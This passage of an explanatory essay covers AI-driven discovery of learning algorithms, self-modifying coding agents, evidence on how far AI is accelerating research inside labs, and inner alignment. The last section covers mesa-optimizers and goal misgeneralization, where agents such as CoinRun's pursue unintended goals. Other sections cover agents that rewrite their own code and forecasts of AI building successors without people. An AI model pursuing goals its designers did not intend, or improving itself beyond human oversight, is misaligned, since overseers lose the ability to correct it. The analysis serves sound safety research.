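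The saving comes from what the language model learned in training. DiscoRL's search began with random weights, whereas a language model's first proposal can already contain a value function or PPO's clipping, because its training text included papers and code that use them. This knowledge also makes a success harder to interpret. The search over random formulas used scores to find DQN's loss, but a language model that returns the same loss may have recalled it.

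### A loss for training language models

An early example is DiscoPOP, a loss for teaching a language model which answers people prefer. The training data consists of prompts with two answers, one of which a person preferred. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer, and p₂ the probability that it gives to the rejected one. Let q₁ and q₂ be the same probabilities under a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The loss depends on

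x = β(log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂))

where β is a constant, here 0.05. Training starts at x = 0, and x rises as the model shifts towards the preferred answer. The standard hand-designed method, direct preference optimization, uses the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ˣ), which always falls as x rises.

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, showed GPT-4 several established losses with their scores and asked for a new one. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each proposal, scored it on MT-Bench (a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 grades) and gave GPT-4 the result. After about 100 losses, they singled out this one:

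f(x) = (1 − w) log(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w e⁻ˣ, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.05))

The function f blends two familiar losses, the logistic and the exponential, and the weight w shifts from the first to the second as x rises. Near x = 0, f increases with x, from 0.81 at x = −0.05 to 0.85 at x = 0 and 0.88 at x = 0.05. Because training lowers f, the first updates push the model towards the rejected answer. The push has the wrong sign from about x = −0.12 to x = 0.07 and the right sign everywhere else. Lu and colleagues noticed the odd shape and suggested that it might help by adding randomness. They also suspect that it caused a failure at β = 0.01, where a model that should have written positive film reviews got stuck writing mostly negative ones.

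The table compares DiscoPOP with the logistic loss and three of GPT-4's other proposals. The last two columns show how often a GPT-4 grader chose the trained model's output over GPT-4's answers and over summaries from the human preference data.

| Loss | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Wins against GPT-4 | Wins against human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (hand-designed) | 7.888 | 11.2% | 88.3% |
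| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% | 87.6% |
| Logistic and exponential, fixed equal weights | 7.925 | 10.3% | 86.3% |
| PADLL, a rescaled logistic loss | 7.941 | 14.1% | 88.5% |
| DBAQL, a more complex blend | 7.978 | 10.7% | 84.7% |

MT-Bench scores, the only ones used to guide the search, predicted results on the other tests poorly. DBAQL scored highest on MT-Bench but did worse than the hand-designed loss on both held-out tasks. In comparisons against GPT-4, DiscoPOP scored two percentage points higher than the logistic loss, with a standard error of about one point on each score. PADLL, which simply halves the loss for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order, did at least as well as DiscoPOP. The fixed blend is a useful control because it never pushes in the wrong direction. It did worse than DiscoPOP on both held-out tasks, so the changing weight seems to matter, though nobody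 knows why.

A search without a language model can also find losses of this kind. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searched a space of parametrized functions using simulated robots, then transferred the result to language models. According to the paper, DiscoPOP's search instead optimized the loss directly on its final task.

### Forbidding the known methods

Sygkounas and colleagues tried to force originality by using prompts that banned actor-critic designs, temporal-difference errors and bootstrapping (training an estimate on the agent's own later estimates). These bans cover the core of DQN, PPO, A2C and SAC. They ran two searches with GPT-5.2 and two with Claude 4.5 Opus, each for ten generations. Each generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, or about 1,200 GPU-hours per search. Most of the time, the language model rewrote one major part of a program.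 Otherwise, it combined two parent programs, which the search selected for being both good and unlike each other.

GPT-5.2 wrote better programs than Claude. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2's best programs scored 0.65 and 0.69, while Claude's best scored between 0.37 and 0.47. Sygkounas and colleagues dropped Claude's programs from the later tests. The table shows average returns for the two best GPT-5.2 programs, CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP. The first five tasks were part of the search, and the last five were new. DQN and SAC share a column because DQN handles only discrete actions and the researchers ran SAC only on continuous ones.

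| Task | PPO | A2C | DQN or SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 247 | 247 | 250 | 241 | 261 |
| MountainCar | −128 | −134 | −148 | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | −64 | −214 | −62 | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,579 | 796 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | −3.2 | −6.5 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 49 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
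| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 802 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −32.4 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

An evolved rule has the best average on three tasks, ties on two and loses on five. Only the win on Swimmer is large, though it is also the only win on a new task. On Walker2d, both evolved rules got about half of PPO's return or less.

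The comparison also favors the evolved rules. After the search, the researchers tuned each rule's constants separately for every task, but they describe no such tuning for the baselines. The scores come from each agent's best checkpoint, although many agents trained with the evolved rules got worse later in training. The SAC baseline may also be weak. It scored 4,989 on HalfCheetah, less than half of what public SAC code scored in the RLDiscover tests, though the versions of the task may differ.

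CG-FPD trains a network to predict the outcomes of the agent's actions. It then samples many short sequences of actions, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, samples again near them, and trains the policy to copy the first action of the best plans. This sampling procedure is the cross-entropy method, an established planning technique. The prompt had banned cross-entropy methods by name, and it had also banned imitation learning, which is close to training a policy to copy a planner. So the bans mostly led the language model to use a different part of the existing literature. Sygkounas and colleagues concede that their rules recombine existing mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update.

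However, the bans did not clearly hurt CG-FPD's performance. When the researchers gave its planner a value estimate trained by temporal-difference learning, peak returns fell on all three tasks they report, for example from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, though results varied less between seeds. A learning rule can therefore work without value estimates, which is a useful finding even if the rule's parts are old.

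### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve applies the same loop to programs of many kinds, with Gemini models writing the code. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini that made the calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore helps to train the models it uses, but halving the training time would take about 69 gains of 1%. This gain also left Gemini's learning rule unchanged, because it came from doing the same arithmetic in less time.

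AlphaEvolve comes closer to learning how to learn. It evolved a gradient-based procedure for finding new ways to multiply matrices, changing the procedure's optimizer, loss and weight initialization. The procedure found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, beating the best previous method, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It can't have recalled those improvements, because nobody had published them.

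These figures come from the company, but the company does use the system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in a post since updated, report that Google Cloud made it generally available in July 2026.

People still do much of the work needed to use AlphaEvolve. DeepMind says that most of the mathematical experiments took hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert users spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. They often worked out what they wanted only after seeing what it did with their first attempt.

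### Learning algorithms for games

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to improve counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a family of hand-designed methods for games with hidden information, such as poker. At each decision, CFR keeps a running total of regret for every action, meaning how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It plays actions in proportion to their positive regret and outputs an average of the strategies it played. The measure of success is exploitability, the average amount players could gain by switching to the best reply.

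The search started from CFR+, an existing variant, and scored each program on four small games after 1,000 iterations. Its winner, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability of all the methods tested on 15 of 18 games, 14 of which were not in the search. Li and colleagues then removed its features one at a time. Three of them did most of the work:

- The final average leaves out the first 500 iterations, when the strategies are still poor.
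- Negative regret fades fast. By the hundredth iteration, each step keeps 99.9% of a positive total but only 39% of a negative one, so an action that once did badly soon gets another chance.
- The next strategy depends partly on a guess that the latest regrets will recur.

The first feature may be fitted to the search, since 500 is half of the 1,000 iterations each program got, and a longer run might need a different number. The second is an extreme version of a known idea, since a hand-designed variant already discounted positive and negative regret at different rates.

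Other features were overfitted to the four training games. Removing volatility tracking raised VAD-CFR's typical exploitability about sevenfold on those games but only 7% on the others. Li and colleagues wrote a simpler version, WOP-CFR, that keeps only the three main features. It was about six times worse than VAD-CFR on the training games but 24% better on the rest. A second search, for a method that builds up a population of strategies, also produced an algorithm that people could simplify and slightly improve.

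So the best algorithms in the study are partly the work of the researchers who simplified them. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend using the language model to generate proposals for people to test and distill. They ran AlphaEvolve only once for each kind of algorithm, and most of the test games were larger versions of the training games or closely related to them.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of four similar systems on problems from mathematics and programming contests. The most common edit was tuning a number. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the language models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same search. None of the tasks involved a learning rule, but the pattern fits what happened to VAD-CFR, where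 a few changes were valuable and many others did little.

### Hidden test tasks

Most of these studies report their best results. A benchmark gives a better idea of average performance. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for algorithm discovery agents, language model systems that write, run and revise machine learning algorithms. Its generator, DiscoGen, assembles each task by choosing a field, the parts of the algorithm that the agent must write, and the datasets. It can produce about 99 billion tasks, although 98% of them are in multi-agent RL.

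DiscoBench is a small fixed set of these tasks. For example, an agent might have to write a loss function for RL, starting from an empty file. It can test its ideas on some environments. Only after it finishes does the benchmark create other environments and train new RL agents in them with that loss, so the agent can't tune its algorithm to the test. For comparison, the benchmark also runs standard human-written code in place of the agent's.

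| | Valid solutions | Elo on known tasks | Elo on hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard code | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |

Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses. On hidden tasks, the standard code rated 146 points above DeepSeek-V3.2, which means winning about 70% of comparisons. The gap on known tasks was only 98 points, which suggests some overfitting. Failed attempts lowered an agent's rating only in comparisons with other agents, so they don't explain why it rated below the standard code. When the agents had to write every part of the algorithm at once, the best success rate fell to 40.5%.

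This is a poor result, since an agent could have matched the standard code by correctly writing out a well-known algorithm. Many failures came from syntax errors, or from code that worked only for data of one shape. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced valid solutions 92.4% of the time when it started from the standard code and 75.4% when it started from empty files. The algorithms that started from the standard code often stayed close to it. Goldie and colleagues' 2025 comparison of search methods had found the same tendency.

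All three models date from 2025 and have open weights. This kept the experiments affordable and reproducible, but it also makes the scores a weak guide to what the strongest models can do in late 2026. Results can depend heavily on the model, as shown by the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus in the search by Sygkounas and colleagues.

Goldie and colleagues also ran a small version of the scaling experiment that DiscoRL lacks. A second language model revised the agent's prompt 30 times in every condition, using feedback from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. On hidden datasets, the agent's rating rose from 965 with one task to 1067 with 30. In fields that weren't used to revise the prompt, it rose from 983 to 1024, a gain small enough to be noise. More varied tasks seem to help, at least for improving a prompt.

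### Agents that rewrite their own code

None of these searches changes the human-written procedure that proposes improvements. Clune's group has tried to remove that limit. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), with Clune as a senior author, argue that meta-learning can discover new algorithms but is limited to "first-order improvements". A better learning rule does not improve the search that found it, and people still have to design the search space.

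The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent analyzes its own failures on a coding benchmark, picks a feature to add and edits its own code. The new version joins an archive if it can still edit code. Later rounds draw parents from the whole archive, favoring agents that score well and have few descendants, so a mediocre agent can still lead to better ones.

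After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench (repairs to real software) had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a control in which the original agent made all the modifications, and the control did worse. This comparison is close to the experiment needed to show that one discovery speeds up the next, but it measured benchmark scores, not the time each round took.

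The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agent's tools and ways of working but did not discover a learning rule. The language model's weights, the archive and the method for choosing parents were all fixed. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code, including code for training a new language model, but left this for later because of the cost. Later work has narrowed some of these gaps. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by their descendants because an agent that codes well does not necessarily produce good successors.

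### Does this count as an AI-generating algorithm?

Language models that write learning algorithms probably do support the thesis by Clune's recent standards, since he now accepts human data as a shortcut. They fit his 2019 paper less well, because it described an algorithm that starts from scratch.

The case for counting algorithms written by language models as support is that human researchers also read the literature, combine old ideas and test the results. If a language model does the same job with less human effort, then machines have taken over part of the design of learning algorithms, wherever the ideas came from. AlphaEvolve's new mathematical results show that a system trained on human writing can go beyond it, at least where a program can check the answer. Language model search could also accelerate in a way that the search for DiscoRL could not, because a better language model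 proposes better programs, and some of those programs could help train its successor.

However, Clune's bet was that search would eventually outdo human design, and in these experiments the search depends on human design at every step. The language models came from the manual path, since people chose their architecture and training methods. Their best learning algorithms are variations on published ones, and an attempt to forbid published ideas still produced one. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether a search could find good learning rules from experience alone. LPG and DiscoRL are better evidence, because no language model supplied them with the concept of a value function.

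The disagreement matters most in fields where published ideas are not enough for further progress. If language models mainly recombine those ideas, their searches should slow down once they have tried the good combinations, and only a search that learns from experience could continue. This limit would not apply if the models can invent new ideas. Researchers could test this by training a language model only on text from before a known advance, such as PPO, and letting it search for RL rules. If it found the later idea, or something equally good, it could not have copied it from its training text.

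## How much does this say about automating AI research as a whole?

Designing learning rules is only one part of AI research and is unusually easy to automate, so success there is weak evidence about the rest. Measurements from inside AI companies are more direct evidence, and the newest ones suggest AI is already speeding up research considerably. But the speed-up seems to come mainly from language models that assist researchers, and nobody has publicly traced it to a discovered learning rule.

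### Why learning rules suit automatic search

A search for a learning rule starts with a fixed set of candidates, such as all graphs of up to 20 operations or all possible weights of one network. The computer can score each candidate automatically by training agents and adding up their rewards. Each trial also takes little enough computing that the search can run many of them. Co-Reyes and colleagues got through about 20,000 programs in three days.

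Most research questions lack at least one of these advantages. A researcher asking why a language model makes a certain mistake has no complete list of explanations to search and no automatic way to score them. Ideas for improving pretraining can be scored automatically, but a full-size trial can take weeks on thousands of chips. Researchers therefore test such ideas on small models, and the results can mislead them about how an idea will work at full size, as happened in the search that produced Lion.

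Discovery Loop, a company that Jeff Dean and three other Google veterans founded in August 2026, aims to automate the whole cycle of proposing an experiment, running it and learning from the result. It plans to start with machine learning and to be its own first customer. The company believes its approach will work for any learning loop in science and engineering "with measurable outcomes". That scope is broad, but it excludes questions that nobody knows how to score.

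The searches for learning rules also relied on people to choose the problem, build the environments and judge the value of the results. When a search returned DQN's loss, a person had to recognize it as a well-known formula, because this could not be determined from its score.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes a year, and automation makes a share s of the work k times as fast. The automated part then takes s/k of a year and the rest still takes 1 − s, so

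speed-up = 1/(1 − s + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The values in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured what share of AI research goes into designing learning rules.

| Share of work automated (s) | k = 2 | k = 10 | Unlimited k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

If learning rules made up 10% of the work, a machine that designed them instantly would speed up the whole by a factor of only 1.11. The largest gains in the table come when almost all the work is automated. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, so the possible speedup depends heavily on the few tasks that are hardest to automate.

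As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck of this kind, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The formula leaves out the effects of what the automated work produces. In a hypothetical year, 10% of the time goes into designing learning rules, 50% into waiting for training runs and 40% into everything else. If a machine did the design instantly and found a rule that halved the time of every training run, the same work would take 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 of a year. That is a speed-up of 1.54, compared with 1.11 from automating the design alone. A search that replaces little human work could therefore still matter a great deal if it found a rule that made all later experiments faster. So far there is little evidence of such a rule, since even Lion gave no real speed-up over well-tuned AdamW on language models.

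People can also change how they divide their time, which the formula ignores. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used this to study Anthropic's rising code output. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. A reader of his post gave an example in which coding originally took half of everyone's time. Even if coding became instant, people could at most double their other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. A much larger increase would suggest that the bottleneck is not strict, or that much of the extra code is worth less. An example of the second possibility, from the discussion of the post, is developers who test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

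### How much of its research does Anthropic automate?

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates work on a scale that the research organization Epoch AI developed, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

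According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

These figures describe who does the work, and a company could automate a task without finishing it any sooner. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35. Doubling the speed would also require accelerating work in which Claude assists. For example, making 90% of the work 2.25 times as fast would be enough. This calculation is rough because the index describes the current mix of tasks, whereas s refers to the mix before automation.

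Anthropic is also measuring its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A moderate rating error would not erase the increase from under 1% to 26%, but the increase doesn't measure how much faster research became.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

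Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration. METR reached a different conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after working with the company's internal data for about 11 weeks. The data included training compute figures and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members.

The main evidence is that an index combining scores on many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR therefore estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

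METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR calls that number very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers instead of contributing autonomously.

METR's report is better evidence than the R&D Automation Index because an outside group measured progress itself. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate overall progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

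Outsiders can't check most of the evidence either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. The acceleration is also harder to see without unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts METR's conclusion, grants that progress in public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate.

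In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and that the company's public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since published an estimate closer to METR's, giving a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae attributes the difference to METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models.

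### Why personal productivity can mislead

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR measured. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

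Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by less than that, because researchers also wait for experiments, and twelve times as much labor doesn't produce twelve times as many chips. If labor accounted for 55% of a project's time, doing that labor 12 times as fast would roughly double the project's speed.

Estimates of how much faster labor must become to double overall progress differ widely. Anthropic once put the necessary gain at roughly ten times the gain it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interpreted this as about 40-fold and considered it far too high. Redwood guessed about fivefold, and interpreted a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eightfold. The last column below puts these estimates into the simple bottleneck formula, which none of these groups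 used.

| Estimate | Labor speed-up needed to double progress | Share of time that labor would take up |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 63% |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood reads it | 8 | 57% |
| Anthropic, as Redwood reads it | 40 | 51% |

An eightfold disagreement about labor corresponds to a difference of only about 11 percentage points in the share, s. Near such a bottleneck, small errors in s lead to large errors in the required k, so people who mostly agree about how research works can still make very different forecasts. Better surveys won't settle the disagreement unless someone also measures what researchers spend their time waiting for.

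### Can agents carry a project to the end?

OpenAI defines its "automated research intern" as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of building one, by its own measurements, with people still setting the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028.

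Agents have improved quickly at research tasks with a known answer. In the benchmark CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Each attempt can be scored against the published results, much as a search for learning rules can score each rule by the returns of the agents trained with it.

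Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two machine learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects had a similar outcome.

Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have been strict judges of work on their own questions. But the agents failed at the steps that, under the bottleneck formula, would limit overall progress most. If agents can do the engineering but people must still choose the approach and check the conclusions, faster engineering soon stops helping. Newer models may do better. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),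 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view as being that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

Discovery Loop has made a more ambitious claim with less evidence. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reported that the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models and infrastructure, and that productivity per person among its 43 people was at least ten times what the company had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics". He didn't name the metrics, define a loop or say how many loops led to an improvement. The post also announced a $1.2 billion funding round and invited job applications, so Dean had reason to be upbeat. The number of loops shows that the company can run many experiments automatically, but judging whether they led to discoveries would require results that it has not published.

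### Rule discovery and research agents

A research agent and a search for learning rules can look alike because both repeatedly try a change and measure the result. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy publicized a loop in which an agent runs experiments, critics said he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good data, network architectures and settings. Fortune (2026) pointed out that AutoML mostly relies on random variation or evolution, whereas an agent can read papers and form hypotheses about what to try.

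Research agents and meta-learned learning rules could each succeed without the other. Agents might take over most of the work at AI companies while still training every model with AdamW and a variant of PPO. That would confirm that AI can automate research, but it wouldn't support Clune's claim that learned learning algorithms outdo hand-designed ones. Alternatively, a successor to DiscoRL might use meta-gradients to find a much better learning rule while people still choose every problem and build every environment.

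The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence about assistants and agents. The public parts of METR's report attribute none of it to a discovered learning rule. Anthropic withheld details of what drove the speed-up, so outsiders can't rule out that one contributed, but they have no reason to assume it did. DiscoRL is weak evidence about research agents, because its outer loop didn't involve reading papers or choosing research questions.

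The two lines of evidence overlap in agents that write learning algorithms. The agents that did poorly on DiscoBench ran on older models than those METR studied. Rerunning the benchmark with current models would be a cheap way to test whether progress in research assistance carries over to finding learning rules.

### Has one discovery sped up the next?

Discoveries compound only if each one shortens the search for the next, and no published search for RL learning rules has shown this. DiscoRL appeared five years after LPG, but its search did not start from LPG's weights. The researchers' experience carried over instead, as it does in ordinary science.

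Learned optimizers are a closer case. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz et al., 2021) describes a population of learned optimizers that trained themselves without any hand-designed optimizer. Progress was slow at first and sped up as the optimizers improved. This shows that the feedback loop can exist, but the optimizers started out random and so had plenty of easy improvements to make. The loop might not continue once they are as good as the best hand-designed ones.

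The Darwin Gödel Machine also beat its control, but on benchmark scores rather than on the time each round took.

METR's estimate is the strongest evidence of compounding, though it concerns whole models. If AI caused most of the acceleration, earlier models helped to produce later ones faster. But a single doubling of speed doesn't establish a continuing trend. Suppose an advance that used to take 24 months now takes 12. If the next advance of the same size takes six months, progress is compounding, but if it takes 12 again, the company has had a one-time gain in speed.

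METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, and considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. It isn't confident in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast, which extrapolates Anthropic's automation data to near full automation by the end of 2027. Such extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones. The failures in Kirgis and colleagues' projects are a reason to doubt that assumption, since judging open-ended results may be among the last tasks to be automated.

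Repeating METR's measurement on the next generations of models would help to separate a one-time gain from compounding.

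## How could a learned rule change which goals an agent acquires?

Several goals can fit the same training rewards equally well, and the learning rule helps determine which one an agent acquires. A search that ranks rules only by their agents' returns could therefore change what agents pursue without changing their scores. Small experiments support parts of this argument, but they also suggest the training tasks often matter more than the rule.

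### Three things that can differ

The outer loop optimizes a criterion, usually the return that trained agents earn. The learned rule reinforces a separate quantity, such as a learned prediction or the output of a loss network. The trained agent's goal is the outcome its behavior seems to aim at, including in situations it never met in training. In the earlier one-parameter example, the criterion was highest at θ = 3, but the rule pushed θ towards 6.

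In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described a related problem in ordinary training. They call the learning algorithm the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select models the base objective. Training sometimes produces a model that itself runs an optimization, for example by searching through possible plans. They call this model a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly, so it may match the base objective only on the training tasks. They call the problem of making the two match the inner alignment problem.

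In one example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. Testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would show which goal it learned.

Hubinger and colleagues set aside searches for learning rules, which they call meta-optimization. They say that the base objective in RL is generally the expected return. When a discovered rule replaces their base optimizer, there is another possible mismatch, because the search judges the rule by expected return but the rule may push agents towards something else.

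They also compare training to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who may decide not to have children. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, considers evolution a bad analogy for AI training, though his subject is sudden jumps in ability rather than goals. Each generation of animals learns over billions of steps, then dies and loses what it learned. The population's traits shift slightly only after that. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that developers don't train AI with an outer optimizer over learning processes that each start from scratch. But some searches for learning rules do work this way. Evolved Policy Gradients, for example, discarded each agent after scoring it and kept only the adjusted loss. The analogy therefore fits discovered rules better than it fits ordinary training.

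### Same scores, different goals

Suppose an agent sees two features, a coin and a wall, each with the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. Its output is

y = a × coin + b × wall

where the weights a and b start at zero. In training, the coin and the wall always appear together and the agent must output 1. Gradient descent on ½(1 − y)² raises both weights in proportion to the remaining error. If both have a learning rate of 0.1, they stay equal and end at (0.5, 0.5). With rates of 0.05 for the coin and 0.15 for the wall, the agent learns three times faster on the wall, and the weights end at (0.25, 0.75).

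The two rates add up to 0.2 under either rule, so each update shrinks the error by 20%. Both agents output 0.2 after one update and 0.36 after two, and their learning curves are identical. Their behavior differs only when one feature appears without the other.

| Rule | Output for both | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three times faster on the wall | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
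| Three times faster on the coin | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If the agent heads for whichever object gives the higher output, learning faster on the wall produces an agent that goes to walls.

A search that scores agents on the training levels gives these rules equal scores, so the meta-gradient for the balance between the two rates is exactly zero. The balance stays where the search started unless something unrelated shifts it. For example, it might shift because learning quickly about walls helps in another task in the search.

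The search could instead score agents on levels where the coin and the wall appear separately. If the right output is 1 for a coin alone and 0 for a wall alone, the squared errors add up to 0.5 when the agent learns equally fast from both, 1.125 when it learns faster from the wall, and 0.125 when it learns faster from the coin. So a search could also find rules that give agents the intended goal more reliably, provided someone thought to include such levels.

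The LPG and DiscoRL rules don't take the screen image as an input, so they can't favor walls for being walls. But a rule can favor certain kinds of features without any information about what they are. Suppose the wall fills more of the screen, so that its input is 2 instead of 1. After plain gradient descent, the coin contributes 0.2 of the output and the wall 0.8. Lion, an optimizer found by search, moves both weights by the same amount, so the coin contributes a third and the wall two thirds. The hand-designed AdamW would give almost the same result because it rescales each weight's step, so the difference in this example depends on which rule is used, not on whether a person or a search produced it.

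### CoinRun

CoinRun, a simple platform game, presents a neural network with much the same ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents were rewarded only for collecting the coin. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

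In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. An agent that gets stuck or dies has a different problem, because it has lost the skills.

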